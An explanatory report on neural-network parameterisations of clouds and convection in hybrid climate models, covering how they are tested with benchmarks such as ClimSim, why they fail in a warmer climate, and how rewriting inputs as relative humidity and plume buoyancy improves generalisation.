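# Learned components of climate models in a warmer climate, and what the ClimSim benchmark shows about them

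## How a climate model with a learned component works

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how heat, air and water move around the Earth over years or centuries. It divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and applies the laws of fluid motion to them in short time steps. Clouds, turbulence and most rainstorms are far smaller than a cell, so for decades modellers have used formulas to approximate their effects. Some research groups now replace those formulas with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training program tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. The examples often come from a cloud simulation that is too detailed to run for long over the whole globe.

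A hybrid model uses physics to calculate the winds and weather systems, and a network to calculate what happens inside each cell. The network could be both faster and more accurate than the formulas it replaces. But it learns mostly from examples of the present climate, and people mostly want climate models for studying a warmer one.

### Why clouds do not fit on the grid

According to *ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), traditional climate models have cells 80 to 200 km across, but simulating cloud formation accurately needs a grid of 100 m or finer, which takes about a million times as much computation. The number of horizontal cells alone accounts for that factor, since 1,000 × 1,000 cells of 100 m fit in one 100 km cell. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps and more vertical levels, which is probably why other estimates are much higher. Tapio Schneider, a climate physicist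 at the California Institute of Technology, says in Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) that simulating low clouds would take something like 100 billion times the computing power now available.

So modellers use parameterisations, which are formulas that take the average conditions in a cell or column and return the average effect of everything too small for the grid. Given a column of air that is warm and moist near the ground and cold higher up, a convection parameterisation will typically heat the upper levels, dry the lower ones and put some rain on the ground, without simulating individual storms. The formulas contain coefficients that nobody can derive from first principles, so researchers adjust them until the model reproduces past data, which are patchy. "You have to guess a little bit," the cloud physicist George Matheou told Quanta Magazine.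 Two bad guesses can also cancel each other out in today's climate but may not in a different one.

These guesses affect projections of warming. If emissions continue at their present rate, some simulations give 2°C of warming over the next 50 years or so and others give 6°C, and more than half of the variation between predictions comes from the treatment of clouds. Matheou's rule of thumb is that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover shifts the projected warming by several degrees. Yu and colleagues note that current models consistently project more frequent extreme rainfall as the climate warms, but differ widely on how fast it increases. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) write in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* that conventional parameterisations are a leading source of the uncertainty in both warming and rainfall.

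### One time step, with and without the network

Another fix, which takes more computation than better formulas, is to run a small, fine-grained simulation of clouds inside every column of the global grid. A model that does this is called a multi-scale model (also "superparameterisation" or MMF in the literature). The small simulation is the cloud-resolving model, and the global model around it is the host model. In the version that Lin and colleagues used, each cloud-resolving model is a two-dimensional slice of 32 columns, each 4 km wide. "Cloud-resolving" is a slight overstatement, since 4 km is still forty times coarser than 100 m.

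Yu and colleagues worked with E3SM-MMF, a multi-scale model that the US Department of Energy supports. One of its time steps covers 20 simulated minutes and goes roughly like this:

1. The host model moves air, heat and moisture between its columns. Each column then has a temperature, a humidity, a wind and an amount of cloud water and ice at each of 60 levels.
2. The host model passes the column to the cloud-resolving model inside it, along with conditions at the edges, such as the sunlight arriving at the top and the heat and moisture rising from the surface.
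3. The cloud-resolving model runs through many shorter steps of its own, in which clouds form, mix with the air around them and rain out.
4. The cloud-resolving model averages the outcome across its narrow columns and returns tendencies, meaning the rates at which small-scale processes changed each quantity. The host model's land surface also needs the rain, the snow and the radiation that reach the ground.
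5. The host model applies the tendencies to its column and begins the next step.

A tendency is the change in a quantity divided by the time the change takes. If a level goes into the cloud-resolving model at 260.00 K and comes out at 260.06 K, the heating tendency is 0.06 K divided by 1,200 seconds, or 0.00005 K per second. At that rate, the level would warm by about 4 degrees in a day.

The network replaces the cloud-resolving model, and the rest of the host model stays the same. It takes the same column as input and returns the same kinds of tendency, but calculates them in one pass instead of many short steps. To train the network, researchers run the multi-scale model once, save every column before and after the small-scale calculation, and fit the network to the pairs. Yu and colleagues published ten simulated years of such pairs as the ClimSim dataset. This kind of network is called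 a learned parameterisation, and a run of the host model that uses one is called a hybrid simulation.

At best, then, the network matches the cloud-resolving model, including the limitations of its 4 km columns. The tendencies depend partly on how the clouds were arranged inside the cloud-resolving model when the step began, but the network receives only averages for the whole column. Two columns with identical inputs can therefore have different correct tendencies, so some error is unavoidable.

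### How researchers test a network

An offline test gives the network stored columns from a file, one column and one time step at a time, and compares its tendencies with those in the file. The network's errors don't affect its later inputs, which also come from the file. In an online, or coupled, test, the network runs inside the host model and its errors feed back into its later inputs. If it heats the air at 10 km slightly too much, the column it receives 20 minutes later is slightly too warm at that height. A simulated year of E3SM-MMF has 26,280 such steps. Sometimes the errors level off, and sometimes they push the atmosphere into states that occur nowhere in the training data, where the network becomes even less accurate and the simulation crashes.

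Yu and colleagues ran three hybrid simulations with a plain feed-forward network, and all three crashed within two simulated months. Every run with a U-Net, a more elaborate design that here also received information from earlier time steps, completed the simulated year. The U-Net also had better offline scores, but they warn that better offline scores do not necessarily lead to better online results.

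The usual offline score is R², the share of variance that a prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared departures of the true values from their mean)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The best-tuned plain network in Yu and colleagues' offline tests scored 0.98 for the sunlight absorbed at the surface, 0.59 for the heating tendency and −38.7 for the rain rate. The rain score is probably due as much to how R² was calculated as to the network. Yu and colleagues compute R² separately at each location and then average, so a few places where it hardly ever rains can be enough to make the average very negative.

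The common measure for online tests is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the hybrid simulation and a reference run of the multi-scale model. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees have a plain average of 2 degrees but an RMSE of about 2.6. Yu and colleagues compare monthly averages, weighted by the mass of air in each cell, and the temperature error of their best U-Nets stayed around 2 degrees for the whole year. No hybrid can reach zero error, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Even two runs of the reference model diverge when they differ by tiny rounding errors, and Yu and colleagues ran it several times to measure that divergence.

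Chance in training also affects how a network behaves online. Each training run has a random starting point, called the seed, so training the same design on the same dataset with two different seeds produces two different networks. Networks with similar offline scores can behave quite differently online, so a single online run is weak evidence about a design, whether the run succeeds or fails. Yu and colleagues saw such differences when they varied the training settings, and therefore ran three versions of each design.

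All of this applies even when the climate stays the same. A warmer climate adds distribution shift, a difference between the range and mix of inputs in training and in use. For example, if the warmest sea in the training data is at 30°C, the component has not been trained on a column of air over a sea at 34°C. Researchers call a test in-distribution if its data are like the training data and out-of-distribution if they are not.

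Nobody has measurements of the warmer Earth that climate models are meant to describe, but a multi-scale model can simulate one, and a model with a learned component can be tested against that simulation. In a +4K test, the sea surface is 4 degrees warmer than in training. Lin and colleagues, for example, made two reference simulations of an aquaplanet (an Earth covered entirely by ocean, which simplifies the experiment), one with the warmer sea. They trained their networks on the cooler planet and ran the hybrids on both. Such a test measures agreement with the multi-scale model, which may itself be wrong about a warmer world.

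### Three things that go by the name "emulator"

Papers on learned parameterisations often call them "emulators", which causes confusion because climate scientists also use the word for at least two other kinds of program.

One is the whole-atmosphere model, such as ACE2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. ACE2 has no host model and almost no physics equations. It takes a snapshot of the entire atmosphere, predicts what the atmosphere will look like six hours later, and repeats. The version that Quanta Magazine describes learned from about 50 years of the real atmosphere's behaviour, with simulations filling the gaps in the record, so it includes the effect of clouds implicitly, without anyone having written equations for it. ACE2 produced seasonal forecasts in two minutes on a single machine, while a physics-based model can take hours on a supercomputing cluster.

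The other kind predicts climate without simulating weather. Programs built for ClimateBench, a 2022 benchmark, take greenhouse gas emissions and concentrations and return yearly average temperature and rainfall across the globe. They don't advance in steps of minutes or hours or represent individual clouds or storms.

This report focuses on learned parameterisations. It compares them with whole-atmosphere models because those too may be run with warmer oceans than any in their training data, and they contain even less physics. It does not discuss emissions-to-temperature emulators further because they raise different questions.

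### Where hybrid models stand in late 2026

In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) judges that there are still rather few physics-based models with successful learned parameterisations. One reason he gives is that most climate models are in Fortran and most machine learning is in Python, and joining the two is harder than it sounds. The other is that learned components become numerically unstable or produce nonsense more often than standard parameterisations do. He considers these models mostly experimental and says they are progressing more slowly than people expected, but invites readers to send counterexamples.

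Recent work on climate simulations mostly supports him. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) replaced the cloud microphysics in the ICON model (the formation and growth of droplets, ice crystals, rain and snow) with a neural network. The hybrid model ran stably for ten simulated years, which they believe no complete scheme of its type had done before. This required repeated trial runs and hard limits on the network's output, such as not allowing negative amounts of water. The simulated climate was about as close to observations as with the old formulas, but no closer. That is still fairly impressive, because the network was trained on only twelve days of data, all from one winter. Learned components may be doing better in ocean models. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) reports stable global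 runs with several learned parameterisations, and improvements over the baseline model in many cases.

The counterexamples come from weather forecasting, and the oldest is more than twenty years old. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) once used NeuroFlux, a neural-network radiation scheme, in the operational system that fits its model to incoming observations. According to *Robustness of Neural Network Emulations of Radiative Transfer Parameterizations* (2021), NeuroFlux was accurate and about ten times as fast as the original scheme in a model with 31 vertical layers, but it could not be both fast and accurate with 60 layers or more.

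A much larger use came in the summer of 2025, when 38 million Indian farmers received text messages forecasting the start of the monsoon. Graham and Hoyer (2025), both of Google Research, report in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* that the forecasts drew partly on NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of physics equations and a neural network. The forecasts blended NeuralGCM with ECMWF's purely data-driven forecasting model and historical records, so it is hard to say how much the hybrid contributed.

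Other weather services are still testing learned components. *Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme* (2026) describes coupling a learned radiation scheme to China's CMA-GFS forecast model and running ten-day forecasts on a grid twice as fine as the one that supplied the training data. At ECMWF, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, kept the existing parameterisations and had a network add a small correction after every time step. Their first training method cut forecast errors by more than 10% in some cases within the training period, but the gains disappeared on data from outside it. A second method, which took the training periods in random order and averaged over several at once, improved forecasts on unseen data. These tests involved no warming, so a network can fail to generalise even within today's climate.

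These uses do little to weaken Schmidt's judgement about climate projection. A weather forecast starts from fresh observations and lasts days or weeks, so errors have little time to build up and forecasters soon find out whether it was right. In a projection for 2060, errors can build up for decades, and nobody can check the result until then. On 4 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced three years of funding from Google's philanthropic arm to extend NeuralGCM from weather forecasting to decades-long simulations that include an ocean. The plan includes tests in warmer climates that were not in the model's training data, with conventional climate models as the reference. Ai2 describes reliable projection of the future as still "a central research task".

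## The first warming tests, and why a network trained on today's climate errs

Between 2018 and 2020, three papers tested learned parameterisations in a warmer climate. All three found that a parameterisation trained only on the cooler climate made large errors in the tropics of the warmer one. In two of them, a parameterisation trained on both climates worked in both. The causes of the errors are less settled, because researchers have tested some fairly directly and others hardly at all.

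### Two experiments from 2018

*Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (O'Gorman and Dwyer, 2018) used a random forest, a set of ten decision trees, instead of a neural network. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an incoming column's temperature and humidity to match it with a small group of similar training columns, and returns that group's average tendencies. The forest averages the results of its trees, so every output is an average of training examples. The forest therefore conserves energy as well as the examples do and never produces negative rain, but it also can't return a tendency outside their range.

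The test was deliberately easy. The forest learned to copy a conventional convection formula, not a cloud-resolving model, on an aquaplanet without seasons or a daily cycle. The formula always gives the same output for the same column, so randomness did not complicate the learning. The control climate had an average surface air temperature of 288 K (15°C). O'Gorman and Dwyer made the warm climate 6.5 degrees warmer by increasing how much infrared radiation its atmosphere absorbed.

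Within the control climate the forest did well. Its offline R² was 0.82 for the tendencies and 0.95 for rain, and the host model ran stably with it, with a typical error of 0.3 degrees in average temperatures. O'Gorman and Dwyer then compared several ways of training for climate change:

- **Both climates.** One forest per climate, or a single forest trained on a mixture, reproduced the change in rainfall at each latitude. The mixture contained no more columns in total than the single-climate datasets.
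- **Control climate only.** The changes in tropical and subtropical rainfall were wrong and much too large, and the pattern of warming with height was badly distorted. Offline, the forest had no skill at predicting heating within about 25° of the warm climate's equator.
- **Warm climate only.** The forest simulated the change between the two climates well, which was a surprise.

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) ran a similar comparison with a neural network and a multi-scale model, again on an aquaplanet. Their network had nine layers and about half a million adjustable numbers, and they trained it on one simulated year, or around 140 million columns. The network replaced the radiation scheme as well as the cloud-resolving model. In the reference climate, the hybrid simulation ran stably for years and stayed close to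 the multi-scale model.

They then warmed the whole sea surface in steps of 1 degree, up to 4. The network trained on the reference climate failed on the much warmer planets. At +4K, the band of heavy rain near the equator was washed out, and unrealistic heating appeared in and above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. When they ran a network trained only on the +4K planet in the reference climate, its results were realistic at the equator, but it failed at the poles. A third network, trained on half a year from each planet, worked on both and at the temperatures in between, which were not in its training data.

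The network did better in another of their tests, in which they warmed the sea by up to 3 degrees on one side of the planet and cooled it on the other. Although it was trained on the unmodified ocean, its temperature errors stayed below 1 degree in the lower atmosphere. Some of the water was 3 degrees warmer than any in training, so a network can sometimes work outside its training range. The errors were probably small here because the tropical atmosphere spreads heat sideways very efficiently, so a warm patch of sea raises the temperature of the air high above it much less than warming the whole ocean does.

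In the formula that Rasp and colleagues used for sea temperature, the reference climate ranges from 2°C near the poles to 29°C just north of the equator. Adding 4 degrees everywhere makes the sea between roughly 16°S and 23°N warmer than that 29°C maximum. This band covers a third of the planet's surface and is where convection matters most.

### Conservation laws did not help

A neural network doesn't automatically obey physical laws. It can, for example, heat a column of air by more than the energy released by condensing its water. *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) tested whether fixing this would also fix the failure under warming. The study trained three kinds of network on the same sort of aquaplanet: an ordinary one, one penalized during training for violating conservation of mass, energy and radiation, and one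 that calculated some of its outputs from the others so that the budgets balanced exactly.

They tested all three in the deep tropics of a +4K simulation, where the sea was warmer than anywhere in the training data, and all three failed. The errors included a fivefold overestimate of convective moistening, the rate at which storms add water vapour to the air. These failures rule out broken conservation laws as the main cause. A network can balance its budgets perfectly and still put the heating at the wrong height, or make heating and drying too large by the same factor.

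Beucler and colleagues say that the simplest solution would be to train a network on both climates. They chose not to, because they wanted to mimic the real problem of predicting a future climate from observations of the present one.

Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, confirmed the loss with a different atmosphere model. They trained an ordinary network on data from that model, and its average offline R² fell from 0.72 in the training climate to 0.26 with 4 degrees of warming. They call +4K a stringent test. In practice, someone might train a network on recent decades to project the next few, over which the climate would warm much less.

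### How much of the error comes from the change of climate

A network's score can drop in a warmer climate even if the network has generalised well. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a warmer climate may be harder to predict, because its weather is more erratic and has more extremes. A fair test therefore compares the network with one trained in the warm climate. The error ratio does this by dividing the error of a model trained elsewhere by the error of one trained on the test conditions.

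Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, give the numbers needed to calculate it. They simulated two aquaplanets 8 degrees apart, one 4 degrees colder than the reference and the other 4 degrees warmer. The table shows mean squared errors in W²/m⁴ for ordinary networks and for linear regressions, which fit a straight-line relationship between inputs and outputs.

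| Model and training climate | Error on the cold planet | Error on the warm planet |
|---|---|---|
| Network, cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, warm | 386 | 362 |
| Linear regression, cold | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, warm | 328 | 643 |

The warm planet is harder to predict, since even a network trained there has about twice the error that a cold-trained network has on the cold planet. But this explains only a small part of the increase in the cold-trained network's error from 172 to 2,167. Its error ratio is still 6.0, against 1.2 for the cold-trained regression. On the warm planet, the cold-trained network's error is almost three times that of the regression, which it easily beats on the cold planet.

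Rasp and colleagues suspected overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The table is consistent with that, since the regression has far fewer adjustable numbers. The standard remedies had mixed results. Beucler and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a layer that rescales its inputs. With these changes, the cold-trained network's error on the warm planet rose from 2,167 to 3,225, while the warm-trained network's error on the cold planet fell from 386 to 248. Each figure seems to come from a single network, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

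Aquaplanets may also exaggerate the problem. Both 2018 papers note that their training climates had no seasons and no El Niño, which makes parts of the real tropics unusually warm every few years. Beucler and colleagues repeated the experiment in a model with continents and seasons. In that model, the cold-trained network's error in the warm climate was 1.4 times the regression's, compared with 2.9 times on the aquaplanet. The two models differ in other ways too, but this is some evidence that a more varied training climate helps.

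### Humidity outside the training range

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues describe changes of this kind as covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the physical laws connecting them to the outputs stay the same. This is slightly optimistic for a real projection, in which carbon dioxide also increases. The networks of Rasp and colleagues calculated radiation without carbon dioxide as an input, so they could not have responded to an increase in it. The +4K tests avoid this problem by changing only the sea temperature.

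Specific humidity (the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air) changes the most of the usual inputs. At a pressure of 1,000 hPa, close to sea level, air can hold about 22.5 g/kg at 27°C and about 28.4 g/kg at 31°C. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of this maximum, changes little as the climate warms. If it stays at 80%, those 4 degrees of warming raise specific humidity from about 18.0 to 22.7 g/kg, or 26%. If the warmest air in the training data was at 27°C, even saturated air in that data held less than 22.7 g/kg, so the network has no examples of air this humid.

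A network's output for such an input depends on its design. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network is made up of finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line in any direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that this happens almost immediately outside the training range, and proves for two-layer networks that the output quickly approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. Such a network can therefore be accurate outside the training range only if the true relationship is also nearly linear there.

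Rasp and colleagues used a variant, leaky ReLU, which also has only straight pieces. Networks with smooth functions may behave differently. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the proof does not automatically extend to them. It describes how a network using GELU, a smooth function, diverged on both sides of its training range, although the shape of a single GELU unit suggests that the network should flatten out on one side.

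The truth about storms is curved. They depend heavily on how close the air is to saturation, and the saturation humidity rises roughly exponentially with temperature. A network that receives temperature and specific humidity has to combine the two correctly. Suppose that it learned to do so perfectly for air at 27°C and 18.0 g/kg, and continues from there in a straight line. Around that point, each extra gram of vapour per kilogram raises the relative humidity by 4.44 percentage points, and each extra degree lowers it by 4.76 points. For the warmer column the network's estimate is

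80 + (4.7 × 4.44) − (4 × 4.76) ≈ 82%

when the true value is still 80%. The curvature alone costs only 2 points, which is hardly a disaster. But the estimate is the small difference between two effects of around 20 points each. If the network had learned a temperature effect that was a quarter too weak, it would arrive at 87%, and if it ignored temperature it would arrive at 101%, or saturated air. Such a mistake would do little harm in training, because temperature varies so little in the tropics.

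Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) note in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining* that rain also increases exponentially with the total water vapour in a column, so an error of a few percentage points in relative humidity can become a large error in rain and heating. This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether a trained network computes relative humidity internally, but it makes an error of a factor of five easier to understand.

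Of the proposed causes, the best supported is that inputs leave the training range. O'Gorman and Dwyer predicted where their random forest should fail by finding the latitude at which the warm climate's average temperature equals the highest average temperature in the control climate. They got 19° from temperatures near the surface and 24° from temperatures halfway up the atmosphere (by pressure), close to the 25° at which skill disappeared. Outside the training range, the forest returns the tendencies of the most similar columns it was trained on, while a network extrapolates in a straight line, but both fail in the same place. Beucler and colleagues also traced their networks' errors to warm, moist conditions missing from the training data, and replacing specific humidity with relative humidity cut the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten.

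Beucler and colleagues mention two exceptions that generalised well to a warmer climate, Guillaumin and Zanna's network for ocean currents and Molina and colleagues' thunderstorm classifier. Both fit this explanation because they relied mainly on velocities, which warming changes only slightly. However, Molina and colleagues attributed some of their classifier's success to their training method, so the choice of inputs may not be the only reason it generalised well.

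### Storms that reach higher

As the surface warms, storms rise higher before they lose buoyancy, and the top of the weather-producing layer (the tropopause) rises with them. An ordinary network has a separate input and output for each level. If it learns how condensation heats the air at 12 km, its design does not apply this to 14 km, where the physics is much the same but heating was close to zero throughout training.

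Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*, found signs of this shift in the networks themselves. They developed a training method that keeps only the inputs that matter for each output, and applied it separately to a reference climate and a +4K climate. Near the surface, the method picked mostly the same inputs in both. For moistening at around 100 hPa (roughly 16 km up), it picked inputs from higher in the atmosphere in the warmer climate.

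The upward shift is real, but how much of the error it causes on its own is still mostly conjecture. In their 2020 paper, Beucler and colleagues still saw errors linked to the shift after correcting the inputs and outputs for temperature, and they proposed measuring height in a way that moves with the climate. When they later tried this, they saw no visible benefit, possibly because their other corrections already accounted for some of the shift.

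### Inputs that stand in for the real cause

Conditions at different heights in a column tend to change together, partly because storms mix the air. A network can therefore predict rain from a condition that accompanies it rather than one that causes it, without losing accuracy in training.

Brenowitz and Bretherton trained a network on a fine-grained simulation of an aquaplanet, and it crashed the host model within days. Adding 1 g/kg of vapour near the tropopause made the network dry all the air below by more than 10 g/kg per day, which makes no physical sense. Vapour is at that height because a storm has just carried it up, so it is a good sign of rain but does not cause it. After they removed the humidity and temperature of the upper levels from the inputs, the model ran for up to 100 days without crashing.

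Other groups have found similar links. Kühbacher and colleagues found that ordinary networks used temperatures in the stratosphere to predict heating and moistening far below, where the stratosphere should have almost no influence. Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, report that the network that performed best offline had learned non-causal links to rain and did poorly online, while a model without those links ran more stably. However, Kühbacher and colleagues cite earlier work that found no close connection between non-causal links and instability.

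None of these experiments shows that such links cause errors in a warmer climate, though they plausibly could. Temperatures near the tropopause stay almost constant as the surface warms, so a network that uses them as a substitute for temperatures lower down would receive a combination of temperatures that never occurred in training. Beucler and colleagues found that their networks with rewritten inputs relied more on nearby levels and also generalised better. But rewriting the inputs also changed their range, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Kühbacher and colleagues removed the spurious links directly. They expect only limited generalisation from this, because the relevant inputs themselves change with the climate.

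### Why cooling is easier than warming

In the table above, the cold-trained network has an error ratio of 6.0 on the warm planet, while the warm-trained network has a ratio of 2.2 on the cold one. O'Gorman and Dwyer explain the difference by latitude. A column in the tropics of the cool climate resembles a column further from the equator in the warm climate, with a similar surface temperature and tropopause height. Training on the warm climate therefore includes columns like those in the cool tropics, but no part of the cool climate resembles the warm tropics.

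They tested this by training a forest only on the parts of the warm climate more than 25° from the equator. As expected, it failed in the warm tropics, but it predicted the tropics of the control climate well. This is probably the cleanest experiment in the early papers, because it changes only the training examples.

The amount of unfamiliar territory matters less than one might expect. On the +4K planet of Rasp and colleagues, the sea is never below 6°C, and by their formula about a quarter of the reference planet is colder than that. In the other direction, a third of the +4K planet has warmer sea than any on the reference planet. The cold quarter is near the poles, where convection is weak, so mistakes about it have smaller consequences. Temperatures there also vary more from day to day, which widens the range of the training data.

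The network that Rasp and colleagues trained on a warmer climate still failed at the poles, perhaps because it had to calculate radiation, which matters at every latitude, as well as convection. O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest handled only convection.

A network could be trained on a simulation of a climate warmer than any the model will need to project, but it would then depend on how well the detailed simulation represents a warm world. Liu and O'Gorman point out that this is hard to check against observations.

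## Inputs rewritten to look the same in every climate

Beucler and colleagues changed the input quantities that describe each column instead of training on a warmer climate. The errors on the cold and warm aquaplanets in the table above come from their study, which they posted as a preprint in 2021 and published in *Science Advances* in 2024.

Air at 31°C with 22.7 g/kg of vapour lies outside the range of a cooler training climate, but its relative humidity of 80% is ordinary there. If every input could be rewritten in a form that stays within the training range, the network would rarely have to extrapolate. Beucler and colleagues call a relationship between inputs and outputs climate-invariant if it is the same in every climate. Exact invariance is hard to find, so in practice they use the term for relationships that stay roughly the same.

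### The three formulas

The standard network receives temperature and specific humidity at 30 levels, plus surface pressure, incoming sunlight, the sensible heat flux (heat that passes directly from the surface into the air) and the latent heat flux (energy carried by water that evaporates from the surface). Beucler and colleagues rewrote humidity, temperature and the latent heat flux. They left surface pressure and the sensible heat flux unchanged because these vary little with warming.

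Specific humidity becomes relative humidity:

RH = (R_v ÷ R_d) × p × q ÷ e_sat(T)

Here q is specific humidity, p is pressure, and e_sat(T) is the vapour pressure of saturated air at temperature T. R_v and R_d are the gas constants of water vapour and dry air, and their ratio is about 1.6. As air warms, e_sat and the most vapour the air can hold rise together, so relative humidity stays between 0 and 1 in any climate, except in a few slightly supersaturated columns.

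Temperature becomes the buoyancy of an imaginary plume, a parcel of air that rises from near the surface without mixing with the air around it. Buoyancy is the plume's upward acceleration, which depends on how much warmer it is than its surroundings. The inputs don't include the plume's temperature, so Beucler and colleagues estimate it from two energies per kilogram of air:

h_plume = L × q_s + c × T_s

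h_sat = L × q_sat + c × T + g × z

The first is the plume's energy, which stays constant as it rises. The subscript s means "near the surface", L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, and c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. The second is the energy that the surrounding air at height z would have if it were saturated, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The buoyancy is then

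B = g × (h_plume − h_sat) ÷ (κ × c × T), where κ = 1 + L² × q_sat ÷ (R_v × c × T²)

The factor κ is needed because a saturated plume holds part of its surplus energy as vapour. In air at 18°C and 850 hPa (about 1.4 km up), κ is roughly 3.4, so less than a third of the surplus warms the plume.

The air from the earlier example shows why buoyancy changes so little. Its energy near the surface is about 345 kJ/kg at 27°C and 18.0 g/kg, and about 361 kJ/kg at 31°C and 22.7 g/kg. If the air at 850 hPa warms from 18°C to a little over 22°C, its saturated energy also rises by about 16 kJ/kg. The difference between the two energies hardly changes, so the buoyancy input stays nearly the same even though the temperature input rises by more than 4°C. The real tropics warm in roughly this way because storms tie the temperature of the air above to the energy near the surface.

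The latent heat flux (LHF) is divided by the saturation deficit near the surface, which is the amount of vapour the air there could still take up:

LHF ÷ [L × (q_sat,s − q_s)]

Evaporation from the sea is roughly proportional to the wind speed multiplied by this deficit. Dividing evaporation by the deficit leaves a quantity that depends mainly on wind speed and air density, which warming changes much less. The formula sets a minimum of 0.0001 for the deficit to avoid dividing by zero.

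### Simpler formulas that did not work as well

Beucler and colleagues also tried a simpler formula for each input. To compare them, they measured how far each quantity's distribution moved between the cold and the warm planet, using the Hellinger distance. It is 0% for two identical distributions and 100% for two that don't overlap at all. These are their results for the aquaplanets 8 degrees apart:

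| Input | Standard form | Simpler formula | Chosen formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity at 600 hPa | 35.1% | 36.5% (saturation deficit) | 8.2% (relative humidity) |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 64.3% | 6.2% (difference from near-surface temperature) | 14.7% (plume buoyancy) |
| Temperature at 150 hPa | 33.5% | 53.7% (difference from near-surface temperature) | 42.2% (plume buoyancy) |
| Latent heat flux | 14.5% | 9.5% (divided by near-surface humidity) | 9.9% (divided by saturation deficit) |

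The saturation deficit fails as a humidity input because it grows with warming, as specific humidity does. At 80% relative humidity, it increases by about a quarter, from 4.5 g/kg at 27°C to 5.7 g/kg at 31°C.

Subtracting the near-surface temperature works very well in the lower atmosphere, which warms by a similar amount at every height. It fails near the tropopause, where temperatures stay almost constant as the surface warms, so the difference keeps growing. In tests, the subtraction also made the network considerably less accurate in the middle latitudes of the warmer climate.

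Dividing the latent heat flux by humidity works poorly where the air is very dry, because the divisor is close to zero. It also fails over polar oceans, where vapour can condense onto the surface and make the flux negative.

Some of the chosen formulas shift more between climates than the alternatives. On the aquaplanet, plume buoyancy at 150 hPa shifts more than temperature does. Dividing by the saturation deficit gives a slightly larger shift than dividing by humidity, but the network generalised better with the saturation deficit. In a model with continents, the rewritten flux shifts more than the original (14.0% against 12.5%), probably in part because evaporation over land doesn't follow the formula for the sea.

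For this reason, Beucler and colleagues use the distributions only as a first filter. They then try a formula in a linear regression, which is quick to train, and train a full network only if the regression generalises better. This procedure can still mislead. Rewriting temperature alone seemed to do harm, and the benefit appeared only after they had rewritten humidity as well. Humidity changes so much with warming that the errors it caused probably hid any gain from rewriting temperature.

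### Errors before and after

Beucler and colleagues gave all their networks the same design, with seven layers and about 123,000 parameters, and trained each pair on the same columns. Only the inputs differed. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴ for two multi-scale models, one an aquaplanet and the other with continents and seasons. In both, the warm climate is 8 degrees warmer than the cold one.

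| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Standard inputs | Rewritten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaplanet | Cold | Cold | 172 | 169 |
| Aquaplanet | Cold | Warm | 2,167 | 422 |
| Aquaplanet | Warm | Warm | 362 | 355 |
| Aquaplanet | Warm | Cold | 386 | 199 |
| With continents | Cold | Cold | 116 | 114 |
| With continents | Cold | Warm | 709 | 292 |

On the aquaplanet, rewriting the inputs removes about 97% of the cold-trained network's excess error relative to a network trained on the warm planet with standard inputs, which has an error of 362. The error ratio falls from 6.0 to 1.2. In the warm tropics, where the sea is warmer than anywhere in the training data, the error is within about 25% of that of a network trained there. Most of the improvement comes from relative humidity. Adding buoyancy further reduces the error for all four outputs, and adding the rewritten latent heat flux reduces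 it for all except heating by sunlight.

Rewriting the inputs does not increase the networks' error in the training climate. It slightly increases the error of the linear regressions on the cold aquaplanet, from 288 to 295, and it helps them less than the networks on the warm one, where their error falls from 759 to 671. With continents, the rewritten inputs still remove much of the extra error in the warmer climate, but a smaller share than on the aquaplanet. The error still rises from 114 to 292. Part of that increase may occur because the warmer climate is harder to predict, but the published errors include no network trained on the warm version of that model.

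The third model, SAM, simulates the whole aquaplanet on one fine grid, without a separate cloud-resolving model in each column. Researchers average its output to a coarser grid to make training examples. Beucler and colleagues had only two SAM climates, 4 degrees apart. The standard network again failed in the warm tropics, and rewriting temperature and humidity mostly corrected its predicted heating there. The rewriting reduced accuracy somewhat at high latitudes, partly because falling cloud ice is hard to predict across climates.

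They also tried rewriting the outputs, predicting a tendency's rank within its distribution instead of its size. This requires knowing the distribution of tendencies in the warmer climate. Even with that knowledge, the best version raised R² on the warm aquaplanet only from 0.58 to 0.62.

### What the repair says about the cause

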